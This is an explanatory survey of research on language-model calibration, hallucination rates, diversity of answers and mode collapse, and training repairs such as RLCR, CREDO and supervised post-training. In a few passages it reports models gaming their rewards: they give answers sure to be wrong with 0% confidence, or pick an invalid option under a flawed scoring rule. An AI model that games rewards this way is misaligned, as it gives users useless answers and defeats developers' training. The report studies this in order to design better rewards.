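The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a set of factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct:

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}.$$

This rate measures guessing, since it is based on how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. The lowest rate on the test's results page is 4%, shared by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

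Developers can change this rate a lot without teaching a model many more facts. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that, on an earlier version of the test, the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly.

A low guessing rate doesn't mean that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the results page, at 8%, and evidently declines most of the questions it can't answer. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It failed to answer 21% correctly, so its guessing rate is 12 out of 21, or about 57%. A model with 20% accuracy and a guessing rate of 15% would give just as many wrong answers.

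The rate also doesn't measure calibration. For example, suppose three models are each asked 100 questions. Each model's best answer has a 90% chance of being right on 80 of the questions and a 10% chance on the other 20.

| What the model does | Guessing rate | Calibration of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the 80, says "90% sure", declines the rest | 29% | Perfect |
| Answers the 80, says "certain", declines the rest | 29% | Off by 10 points |
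| Answers all 100, says "90% sure" or "10% sure" | 100% | Perfect |

The guessing rate doesn't depend on a model's stated confidence, so it can't distinguish the first two models. The model that answers everything gets the worst possible result, even though its stated confidence shows users exactly which answers to doubt.

Even a perfectly calibrated model that declines whenever it should will usually have a guessing rate above zero. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50% under Kalai and colleagues' rule. A model that is 60% sure should therefore answer, and four in ten answers given at that confidence will count as hallucinations.

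## When the spread of answers is itself wanted

If two friends ask a chatbot to flip a coin to decide who washes up, neither "heads" nor "tails" is the better answer. The chatbot is useful only if it says heads about half the time, because a friend who knew that it nearly always said heads could win nearly every toss. When the options are equally good and the user wants an unpredictable choice, the best policy is to randomize, so a model that always gives the same answer fails as a policy as well as a predictor. Christiano expected a good policy to repeat answer A because A was more likely to be right than B, which isn't true of heads and tails.

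Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for random choices, 200 times for each kind:

| Request | Favourite answer | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| A coin flip | heads | 85% |
| A number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% |
| A number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% |
| A letter | G | 47% |

When told not to pick 42, the model picked 37 in 52% of its replies. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it always answered A. Swapping the percentages switched its answer to B, so it was responding to the instruction. Newer models differ widely. Asked for a number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 all 200 times, while GPT-5.4's most common answer, 73, made up only 11% of its replies.

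### Why rewarding each flip can't make the coin fair

Suppose developers give one point for "heads" and one point for "tails", since both are valid replies. If the model says heads with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 1 = 1,$$

whatever $p$ is. A model that always says heads earns as much as a fair one. GRPO would leave both models as they are, because every reply scores exactly its group's average.

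When heads and tails receive equal reward, adding a KL penalty only keeps the model at its starting distribution. If the base model outputs heads 60% of the time, the tuned model will too. But if the reward for heads is just 0.01 higher than for tails, the 60% becomes 80% with a penalty weight of β = 0.01 and 99.6% with β = 0.002.

A developer could cancel the original bias by rewarding tails slightly more. At β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.04 would lower the probability of heads from 60% to 50%. But the right bonus depends on the base model's bias for that particular prompt, and with no penalty any bonus would make the model always output tails. Teaching fairness directly requires a score that depends on how often the model gives each answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome. If the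 model outputs heads 80% of the time, a reward of 1 becomes 1.25 for heads and 5 for tails, so training moves probability towards tails until the two rewards are equal at 50%.

Human preferences can easily supply the slight difference that breaks a tie. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of responses that people had rated equally correct. Raters tended to find the response that a base model considered more probable more helpful, which suggests a preference for familiar text. If the reward includes α times the logarithm of the base model's probability, then among otherwise equally good responses the best policy is

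$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}.$$

When α is five times β, an original probability of 60% becomes 92%. A higher temperature would in principle undo this sharpening, but in practice the sharpening can be too strong. Jang and colleagues calculate that, for a gap as large as some they measured in GPT-4o, producing a 70/30 split would take a temperature near 17, while the highest setting available to users is 2.

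Rewards aren't the only reason a model's answers lack the wanted spread. Jang and colleagues measured the share of a model's probability that would have to move to match the distribution they had asked for. In the OLMo 2 family, this error was 24% for the base model and 32% after training on example answers, which uses log loss. It rose to 41% after preference training and 44% after training with checkable rewards. Log loss trains a model to match its examples, so it would teach a fair coin if half the example flips were heads, but it would also teach a narrow range of answers if the examples were narrow. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its tuning data. It also cites work by Liu in which training on examples preserved variety and preference training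 reduced it, so the stage that reduces variety may differ between models.

### Calibration to a population

When a model is asked to flip a coin, the right spread of answers follows from the request. When it is asked to answer as a randomly chosen American adult would, the right spread is the spread of American adults' answers. A model is calibrated to a population if it gives each answer as often as that population does. If 10% of a population says that the Earth is flat, a model calibrated to that population gives that answer 10% of the time.

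Calibration to a population's answers differs from calibration to the truth. If 10% of a population says the Earth is flat, a model that gives "flat" 10% matches the population exactly but is badly wrong about the Earth. The two can coincide on exam questions whose answers the writers knew. They differ wherever people are mistaken or disagree about values, and a question of taste may have no true answer to calibrate to.

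In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call a model that matches a population in this way distributionally pluralistic. They contrast this with Overton pluralism, in which a model presents all the reasonable answers to a question, often together in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society considers acceptable at a given time.

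If a model is to match a population's spread of answers, someone has to choose the population, and it is unclear which one a general chatbot should match. The model will also express that population's harmful views as often as its members hold them. Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable, and a model that gives fringe views equal space creates a false balance.

Sorensen and colleagues suspected that moving from log loss to preference training reduces distributional pluralism. They compared the distributions of models' answers with survey results using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For American respondents, the distance rose from 0.37 in the base Llama 2 13B to 0.53 in its tuned version, and from 0.36 to 0.52 in Gemma 7B. The distance hardly changed for GPT-3, and on a personality questionnaire the tuned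 GPT-3's answers were closer to people's than the base model's were. They advise caution about the GPT-3 results because they couldn't confirm which base model OpenAI had tuned.

### One view at a time or all of them together

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) asked whether the views that tuning removes from the spread of answers reappear inside each answer. They put 434 contested yes-or-no questions to the base and tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, five times each. The base model mostly answered yes or no, and its answers to the same question often differed. The tuned model mostly presented both sides, and did so consistently. Its answers averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model.

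On a separate set of open-ended questions, they looked for useful material that the tuned model had left out. When a base model's answer included something the tuned model's lacked, GPT-4 generally rated the base model's answer unhelpful. They conclude that most of the apparent loss of variety comes from dropping poor answers and combining good ones. This is good evidence about long answers to contested questions, though it comes from a small, old model and relies on another model's ratings. It doesn't apply to requests for one coin flip or one short story, where there is no room to combine the alternatives.

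Rewarding each answer separately can teach a model Overton pluralism, because one answer can contain every view and raters can score it for doing so. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do this. Distributional pluralism has the same problem as the coin, because no single answer shows whether the spread of answers is right.

In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend argue that combining views in one answer is more rational than sampling one of them. They imagine asking a model whether the Earth is flat or round. A model that samples opinions in the proportions found by a survey of American adults would say "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% of the time and "not sure" 10% of the time. A model that combines them would always reply that most people believe the Earth is round and a minority believe it is flat despite the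 scientific evidence.

Critics of sampling have two objections. First, a person who asks once hears one opinion, stated with full confidence, and learns nothing about the others, which would be a problem even if every opinion were legitimate. Second, the share of people who hold a belief is a poor estimate of whether it is true. A model trained on the evidence shouldn't give a flat Earth a 10% probability just because 10% of people believe in it.

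Both objections are convincing when someone wants to know about the Earth. But the second objection implies that the objectors' own preferred reply could be better, because it reports what people believe when it could just say that the Earth is round.

### When sampling is the task

Suppose a researcher wants 1,000 simulated people to answer the same question, perhaps to try out a survey before paying real respondents. Neither objection applies. The researcher sees all the answers, so sampling doesn't hide the range of opinion, and the Earth's actual shape doesn't matter because the survey is about beliefs. The simulation would be useless if all 1,000 simulated people answered that most people believe the Earth is round. Wagner and Abend's example therefore shows that sampling opinions is a bad way to inform one person, but not that models have no reason to do it.

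They still have a good reply, which is that we can ask the model for the percentages directly. Jang and colleagues tested this on 100 questions from real American opinion surveys. In the usual method, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different people, each described by race, sex, age, education, income and political party. On average, 46% of the resulting answers would have had to change to match the survey. When GPT-4o instead estimated the percentages in a single reply, the error was 22%. Even on the 25 questions where these estimates were worst, their error was 34%, compared with 49% for the simulated people.

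A smaller test repeated each combination of a question and a description of a person 50 times, and 57% of the combinations produced the same answer every time. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a real person would usually repeat their answer too, but each description fits many real people who disagree with one another. The totals would still have been accurate if the fixed answers had differed in the right proportions from one description to the next. The totals were inaccurate, and matching the descriptions to the actual respondents didn't improve them.

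Training a model on a group's own text seems to preserve more of the group's disagreement than telling the model to play a member of the group. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compared the two methods on 193 survey questions. Simulated liberals all gave the same answer to 17 questions when the model was told to play a liberal, and to 6 when it was trained on liberals' text. For simulated men, the numbers were 7 and 0.

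Asking for percentages is enough if the researcher needs only the totals. A simulation of a town needs an answer from each inhabitant, because that answer affects what the inhabitant does next. For short answers, a program can draw each inhabitant's answer from the percentages the model states. Zhang and colleagues extended this to whole conversations, in which one model tried to persuade another to give money to a children's charity. At each turn, the model being persuaded listed several possible replies, and a program picked one. This brought the donations closer to those of real people than having the model write a single reply each time. With this method, GPT-4.1 did about as well as a smaller model trained on the human conversations.

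### How similar the answers are

People who ask for story ideas or slogans also want variety, but no survey measures how much. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. A separate program scored how similar pairs of responses were in meaning, with a maximum score of 1. For 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity between the model's own responses was above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models produced exactly the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success.

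Jiang and colleagues used pairs of responses to different requests as their baseline, and these score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible responses to the same request will score far higher than that. They found that pairs answering the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

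Schaeffer and colleagues found that 15 newer models, when asked to write a metaphor about time, used a river in 80.5% of 750 responses. The figure was 90.2% for the responses they obtained from the original study. Whether this counts as collapse depends on what people would write, which neither study measured. The river is a very old metaphor for time, and a model calibrated to human writers might use it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

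A human baseline would show whether the models are calibrated to people, but not whether they are useful. A poet who asks for ideas, for example, may want rivers to come up far less often than they would in people's answers.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' verbalized sampling applies the idea of reporting a distribution to creative work. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each. By the researchers' measure, this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one piece at a time. They also tracked a 70-billion-parameter model through its tuning. After preference training, poems requested one at a time had 24% of the base model's variety, while verbalized sampling kept 67%, so a different prompt could still recover much of the variety that seemed lost.

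It is less clear that the probabilities matter. Zhang and colleagues had people rate how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | A plain list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list gave nearly all the improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found little benefit from the probabilities on simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities when asked to list them all and 78% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. A small Llama model covered 92% and 89%, respectively.

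The stated probabilities can also describe the wrong distribution. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states, its stated probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. Those probabilities are a good estimate of how often people write about each state, but someone who wants a state picked at random needs 2% for each.

The answers in a list are also not independent draws. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 20 coin flips at once, the proportions were right, but the model tended to alternate heads and tails and wrote nearly the same sequence every time. Using only the first flip from each list would therefore still give biased results. A separate random number generator has to make the choice, using probabilities that the model can supply. Wagner and Abend point out that writing out all the alternatives first soon becomes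 impractical for long stories.

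## Which repairs each view calls for

A developer who wants to repair a tuned model's calibration has to decide which number to repair. A program that looks things up when the model is unsure can read token probabilities, so it needs them to match how often answers are right. A person reading a reply sees only the words, so only the stated confidence can help them. A forecaster wants an accurate probability for an event, wherever it comes from. Anyone who thinks tuning should preserve calibrated token probabilities will want to repair those. Wagner and Abend think token probabilities describe a choice, so they have more reason to want to repair the model's stated confidence.

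### Supervised training after reward training

Changing the temperature is the easiest way to repair token probabilities, but it makes the same adjustment for every question. Xie and colleagues argue that log loss calibrates a model while reward and preference training make it overconfident, so they instead add a short stage of supervised training with log loss after the reward training.

They measure a model's confidence in two ways. If a question has a fixed set of labels, they divide the token probability of the chosen label by the total for all the labels. If the question is open-ended, they let the model write an answer, ask it whether that answer is correct, and compare the token probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

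They applied the repair to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. The 35,000 training examples came from the training questions of seven tests. On questions with labels, the model learned from the correct labels. On mathematics and trivia, it learned from those of its own answers that were correct, and it also practised judging a mixture of right and wrong answers. For comparison, Xie and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with GRPO and with direct preference optimization (DPO). These are the averages over the seven tests:

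| Further training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The supervised stage reduced the error by almost 80%. The change is clearest on trivia, in the tenth of answers just below the middle when sorted by confidence. Before the repair, the model's average confidence in these answers was 100%, but 45% were right. Afterwards, its average confidence was 46% and 44% were right.

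The experiment gives weaker support to the claim that reward training causes the damage. According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but calibration error fell under both, and only DPO lowered the ranking score. Xie and colleagues attribute the smaller errors to higher accuracy, which is plausible for GRPO, where accuracy rose by 2.4 points and calibration error fell by 2.8. The starting model had also already been through reinforcement learning, so adding a little more is a limited test of its effects.

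The repair lowered accuracy on trivia without reference documents from 54.2% to 52.5%. When Xie and colleagues trained the model on the worked solutions that came with the mathematics questions, accuracy on those questions fell from 92.5% to 83.1%, because the solutions disrupted the model's own way of reasoning. Training the model on its own correct solutions raised accuracy to 94.6%. They used only these seven tests, so the results don't show whether the extra stage weakened other behaviour that reward training had taught, such as following instructions in a long conversation. The test questions also came from the same collections as the training questions, so it's hard to say how well the calibration would carry over to unfamiliar ones.

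Christiano objected that a model sampling from calibrated probabilities gives its second-best answer too often. But a program can take the most likely label without changing the probabilities, so for short answers, Christiano's preferred behaviour doesn't require miscalibrated token probabilities. Xie and colleagues suggest this approach for future work, with training keeping the model calibrated and the sampling method picking the best answer. This is harder with long answers, because taking the most likely word at each step doesn't always produce the best complete answer.

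Xie and colleagues also built the kind of program that needs this repair. It answers a trivia question from memory, and if the model's confidence is below a threshold, it retrieves documents and tries again. With the unrepaired model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a retrieval only from 25% to 31%, because most confidences were near 0 or 1. With the repaired model, the share rose from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the program retrieved documents for 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from always retrieving them.

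Most of this benefit comes from controlling how often the program retrieves documents. When it retrieved about equally often before and after the repair, its gains were similar. It gained 7.9 points by retrieving for 22% of questions before the repair, and 8.3 points by retrieving for 19% after it.

### Rewarding an accurate percentage

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, repair the stated confidence instead. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and then state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

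$$R = a - (q-a)^2.$$

The model earns a point for being right and loses the squared gap between its confidence and the outcome. Suppose again that answer A has a 70% chance of being right and B has 30%. A model that answers A earns $1-(1-q)^2$ if it is right and $-q^2$ if it is wrong, so its expected reward is

$$0.7\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - 0.3q^2 = 0.49 - (q-0.7)^2.$$

The best confidence to state is therefore 0.7.

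| What the model does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Answers A, states 100% | 0.40 |
| Answers A, states 70% | 0.49 |
| Answers B, states 30% | 0.09 |
| Answers A in 70% of replies and B in 30%, with the right confidence for each | 0.37 |

The model gets the most reward by always answering A and stating 70% confidence. Its token probability for A then goes to 1, as it does under a plain correctness reward. A graph like OpenAI's would show this model as badly calibrated, even though the percentages it gives users are accurate. A model that varies its answers in proportion to their chances of being correct gets less reward than one that always answers A and falsely claims certainty.

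RLCR comes close to what Christiano, Wagner and Abend want, which is a policy that gives its best answer and reports how likely that answer is to be right. It also meets the demand by Askell and colleagues that models state calibrated confidence as a matter of honesty. It does not help an auditor who wants to use token probabilities as a separate check on the model's words.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. If developers score only the squared gap, the model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues tried this on a model they had already trained for accuracy, and its accuracy fell to zero.

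The choice of scoring rule matters too. If a logarithmic score replaces the squared gap, a model less than about 65% sure of its best answer would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence in it. In a toy task with five possible outcomes and instructions that allowed an invalid answer, a model trained with the logarithmic score gave the invalid answer almost every time, while one trained with the squared score got 34% right. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic version didn't collapse like this, although it was slightly less accurate than the squared version.

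In their main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on ordinary HotpotQA questions and on six other tests, including trivia, science and mathematics.

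| Source of confidence | Error on HotpotQA | Ranking on HotpotQA | Error on other tests | Ranking on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, token probability of the answer | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR, stated | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA was 63.0% with the correctness reward and 62.1% with RLCR. The first model's calibration error was 0.37, the same as if it had always given 100% confidence. Its token probabilities were almost as badly calibrated, but they separated right answers from wrong ones on HotpotQA slightly better than RLCR's percentages did. So a program that only has to flag doubtful answers might have been able to use those token probabilities instead of RLCR on familiar questions, though not on the other tests.

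Damani and colleagues also tested whether the written analysis of uncertainty caused the improvement. When they asked the model trained with only the correctness reward to write such an analysis, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was still 0.09 when they told it to skip the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

Another reward compared with RLCR gives half a point for declining to answer. This is the threshold rule with the threshold fixed at 50%, so a model has no incentive to estimate its confidence more precisely than above or below 50%. Training with this reward left the error at 0.31.

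RLCR's error of 0.21 on the other tests is still large. When the model answered the same question several times, its confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%, except on the kind of question it had trained on. For other kinds of questions, its stated confidence is therefore a rough guide.

### Whether accuracy suffers

Damani and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy on mathematics either (72.7% against 72.9%), while calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. But across five mathematics tests with Qwen3-8B, Ma and colleagues found that RLCR was 4.3 points less accurate than their own method, which matched plain GRPO.

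The two results are compatible in theory. Damani and colleagues prove that the best policy under their reward is both accurate and calibrated, while Ma and colleagues' argument about conflicting directions concerns how training reaches that policy. The reward formula suggests another possible reason for the loss. If a model states confidence $q$, a right answer scores $2q - q^2$ and a wrong one scores $-q^2$, a difference of $2q$. On a hard question where the model states 10%, a right answer therefore scores only 0.2 points more than a wrong one, compared with a full point under the plain reward. This gives the model little incentive to improve on the hardest questions, which are common in competition mathematics.

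Ma and colleagues avoid the conflict by rewarding the two parts of a response separately. They reward the reasoning and answer only for being correct, and the confidence for being close to a target that combines the correctness of that answer with the share of correct answers in its group. This reduced calibration error from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128.

Even after such training, stated percentages tend to cluster on a few values. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* measured this for both methods and found the equivalent of fewer than ten equally common values. Right and wrong answers often got exactly the same number. Its remedy, called CREDO, returns to token probabilities, but not those of the answer. It reserves two special tokens, which we can call "high" and "low", and defines confidence as

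$$c = \frac{p(\text{high})}{p(\text{high}) + p(\text{low})}.$$

Training adjusts $c$ directly to reduce its squared difference from a target, and uses a reward to train the answer. The model can therefore always give its best answer and still have a token probability that works as a forecast. In tests on mathematics and code, CREDO was more accurate and better calibrated than both RLCR and the method of Ma and colleagues.

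CREDO's target also mixes the correctness of one answer with the average correctness of its group, which makes training more stable but biases the resulting confidence. Suppose the two have equal weight, each group has eight answers, and the model gets a question right half the time. If an answer's reasoning gives it a 90% chance of being right, the ideal confidence under this target is only 72.5%.

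Wagner and Abend could accept this token probability as a forecast, because developers train it to be one. A program that can read logprobs can use it directly, but an ordinary reader would need an interface that displays it.

### When the algorithm distorts a proper score

A forecaster can usually learn only from outcomes, such as whether it rained, because nobody can look up the correct probability. Bereket and Leskovec trained models this way, rewarding each model with the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual outcome. This reward is a proper scoring rule, but training with GRPO still made the forecasts overconfident.

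Bereket and Leskovec first used a simulation where questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own hidden chance of a "yes". They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a cell's activity in real laboratory experiments.

| Training method | Error in the simulation | Error on gene experiments | Ranking on gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
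| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

All these methods compare a forecast's reward with a baseline. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward, and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) averages the rewards of the other forecasts in the group. GRPO subtracts the whole group's average, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Only this division causes the overconfidence, as in the earlier example with forecasts of 65% and 75%.

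The error is self-reinforcing. When forecasts cluster around a probability $f$ above one half, their logarithmic rewards vary about $f/(1-f)$ times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does. Dividing the rewards by that variation shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. For an event with a 70% chance, when forecasts are near 70%, the divided reward is highest on average for a forecast of 84%. Once forecasts have moved to 84%, it is highest for 93%, and then for 97%. In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, GRPO ended up at the highest or lowest probability available, 99% or 1%.

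All four methods did almost equally well at putting forecasts on the right side of 50%, so a developer who checked only that would miss the problem. Damani and colleagues left out the division when they trained with RLCR, so their results depend partly on this choice. *UCPO*, a method presented in 2026, keeps a form of normalization but applies it separately to responses that express uncertainty and those that don't.

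Wagner and Abend's defence of overconfident token probabilities doesn't cover these stated forecasts. But the finding doesn't support the view that reinforcement learning inevitably ruins calibration, because removing one step from the algorithm fixed the calibration. A forecaster who trains a model needs this repair even if the reward is perfectly designed.

### Long answers and the people who read them

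A biography or a medical note contains many claims, and no single percentage covers them all. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines such a text as calibrated for its readers if, after reading it, they answer related questions with calibrated probabilities.

Researchers trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. The base model first wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and a stronger model summarized them in one paragraph that expressed confidence in each claim according to how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band as the answer to a music question, the summary would give that answer with about 90% confidence. Llama then learned to write such summaries itself.

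This stage relies on a base model giving varied answers, since a sharpened model might have named the same band every time. So even someone who thinks a tuned model's token probabilities needn't be calibrated may have a practical reason to keep the base model.

The second stage used reinforcement learning. A separate model simulated the reader by turning each paragraph into probabilities for the possible answers to a question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability this reader gave the correct answer. A nonsensical answer marked "0% sure" would score badly because the reader would give the correct answer little or no probability. The same answer could score well if the reward measured only the accuracy of the model's confidence in its own answer.

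Band and colleagues compared their calibrated model with one they had trained to be factually correct. Both human and simulated readers made much better calibrated forecasts after reading the calibrated model's paragraphs, and their best guesses were at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the advantage carried over from trivia to science and biomedical questions.

The model's stated confidence was also reasonably calibrated in biographies, which it had not been trained on. In one about the racing car designer Rory Byrne, it gave 75% confidence that he had been a chief designer for teams such as Ferrari and McLaren, and expressed uncertainty about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. The version trained for factual accuracy wrote a smooth career history with several false statements and no warning. The calibrated model's biographies were more accurate, but Band and colleagues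 attribute part of that to its less precise claims.

This repair is for people reading an answer, and it responds most directly to the complaint that flat answers mislead them. It needs no assumption about what the model believes. It also gives Wagner and Abend evidence that a policy can communicate uncertainty about many claims at once, which a token probability for the whole text could not do. The evidence from readers is limited because Band and colleagues told them to set aside what they already knew, and many of the model's expressions of confidence were percentages. People may interpret looser phrases differently from the model that played the reader in training.

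### Several answers with a probability for each

A doctor who hears that tuberculosis is 40% likely will want to know what else the patient might have. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR so that one response contains several different answers, each with a confidence. The reward is one point for each correct answer on the list, minus the average squared gap between confidence and correctness. This trains the model to produce the kind of list that verbalized sampling obtains by prompting alone, and the method is close to Wagner and Abend's second-order prediction.

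One experiment compared Qwen3-8B, trained to give three answers, with an RLCR model that gave one answer at a time and was sampled three times. It used medical questions that could have several acceptable diagnoses, HotpotQA questions that had one right answer but lacked some of the information needed, and programming tasks with many possible solutions.

| Task and training | Correct answers per set of three | First answer right | Calibration error of first answer | Tokens per set |
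|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, one answer | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 | 1,378 |
| Diagnosis, three answers | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 | 510 |
| HotpotQA, one answer | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 | 1,782 |
| HotpotQA, three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 | 622 |
| Programming, one answer | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 | 518 |
| Programming, three answers | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 | 251 |

For the single-answer model, "first answer" means one of its three samples. The lists contained more correct answers on all three tasks and used fewer than half as many tokens. Prompting the single-answer model for a list didn't work nearly as well on diagnoses, with 0.49 correct answers per set.

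For diagnoses, the first answer was right 12 points less often. The reward counts correct answers anywhere on the list, so putting the best answer first doesn't increase it. A patient who wants one best guess is better off with the single-answer model, while a doctor deciding which tests to order may prefer the list. Wagner and Abend don't mention this drawback in their argument for reporting distributions, although the programming results show that it isn't inevitable.

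The HotpotQA lists are a more serious problem for a forecaster. The right answer was among the three listed answers less than 30% of the time, and the model's total confidence in its list was off by 44 points on average. Puri and colleagues found that the model had a strong tendency to make its percentages add up to 100%, which training didn't remove. To be calibrated on these questions, the model would have had to leave most of the probability for answers outside its list.
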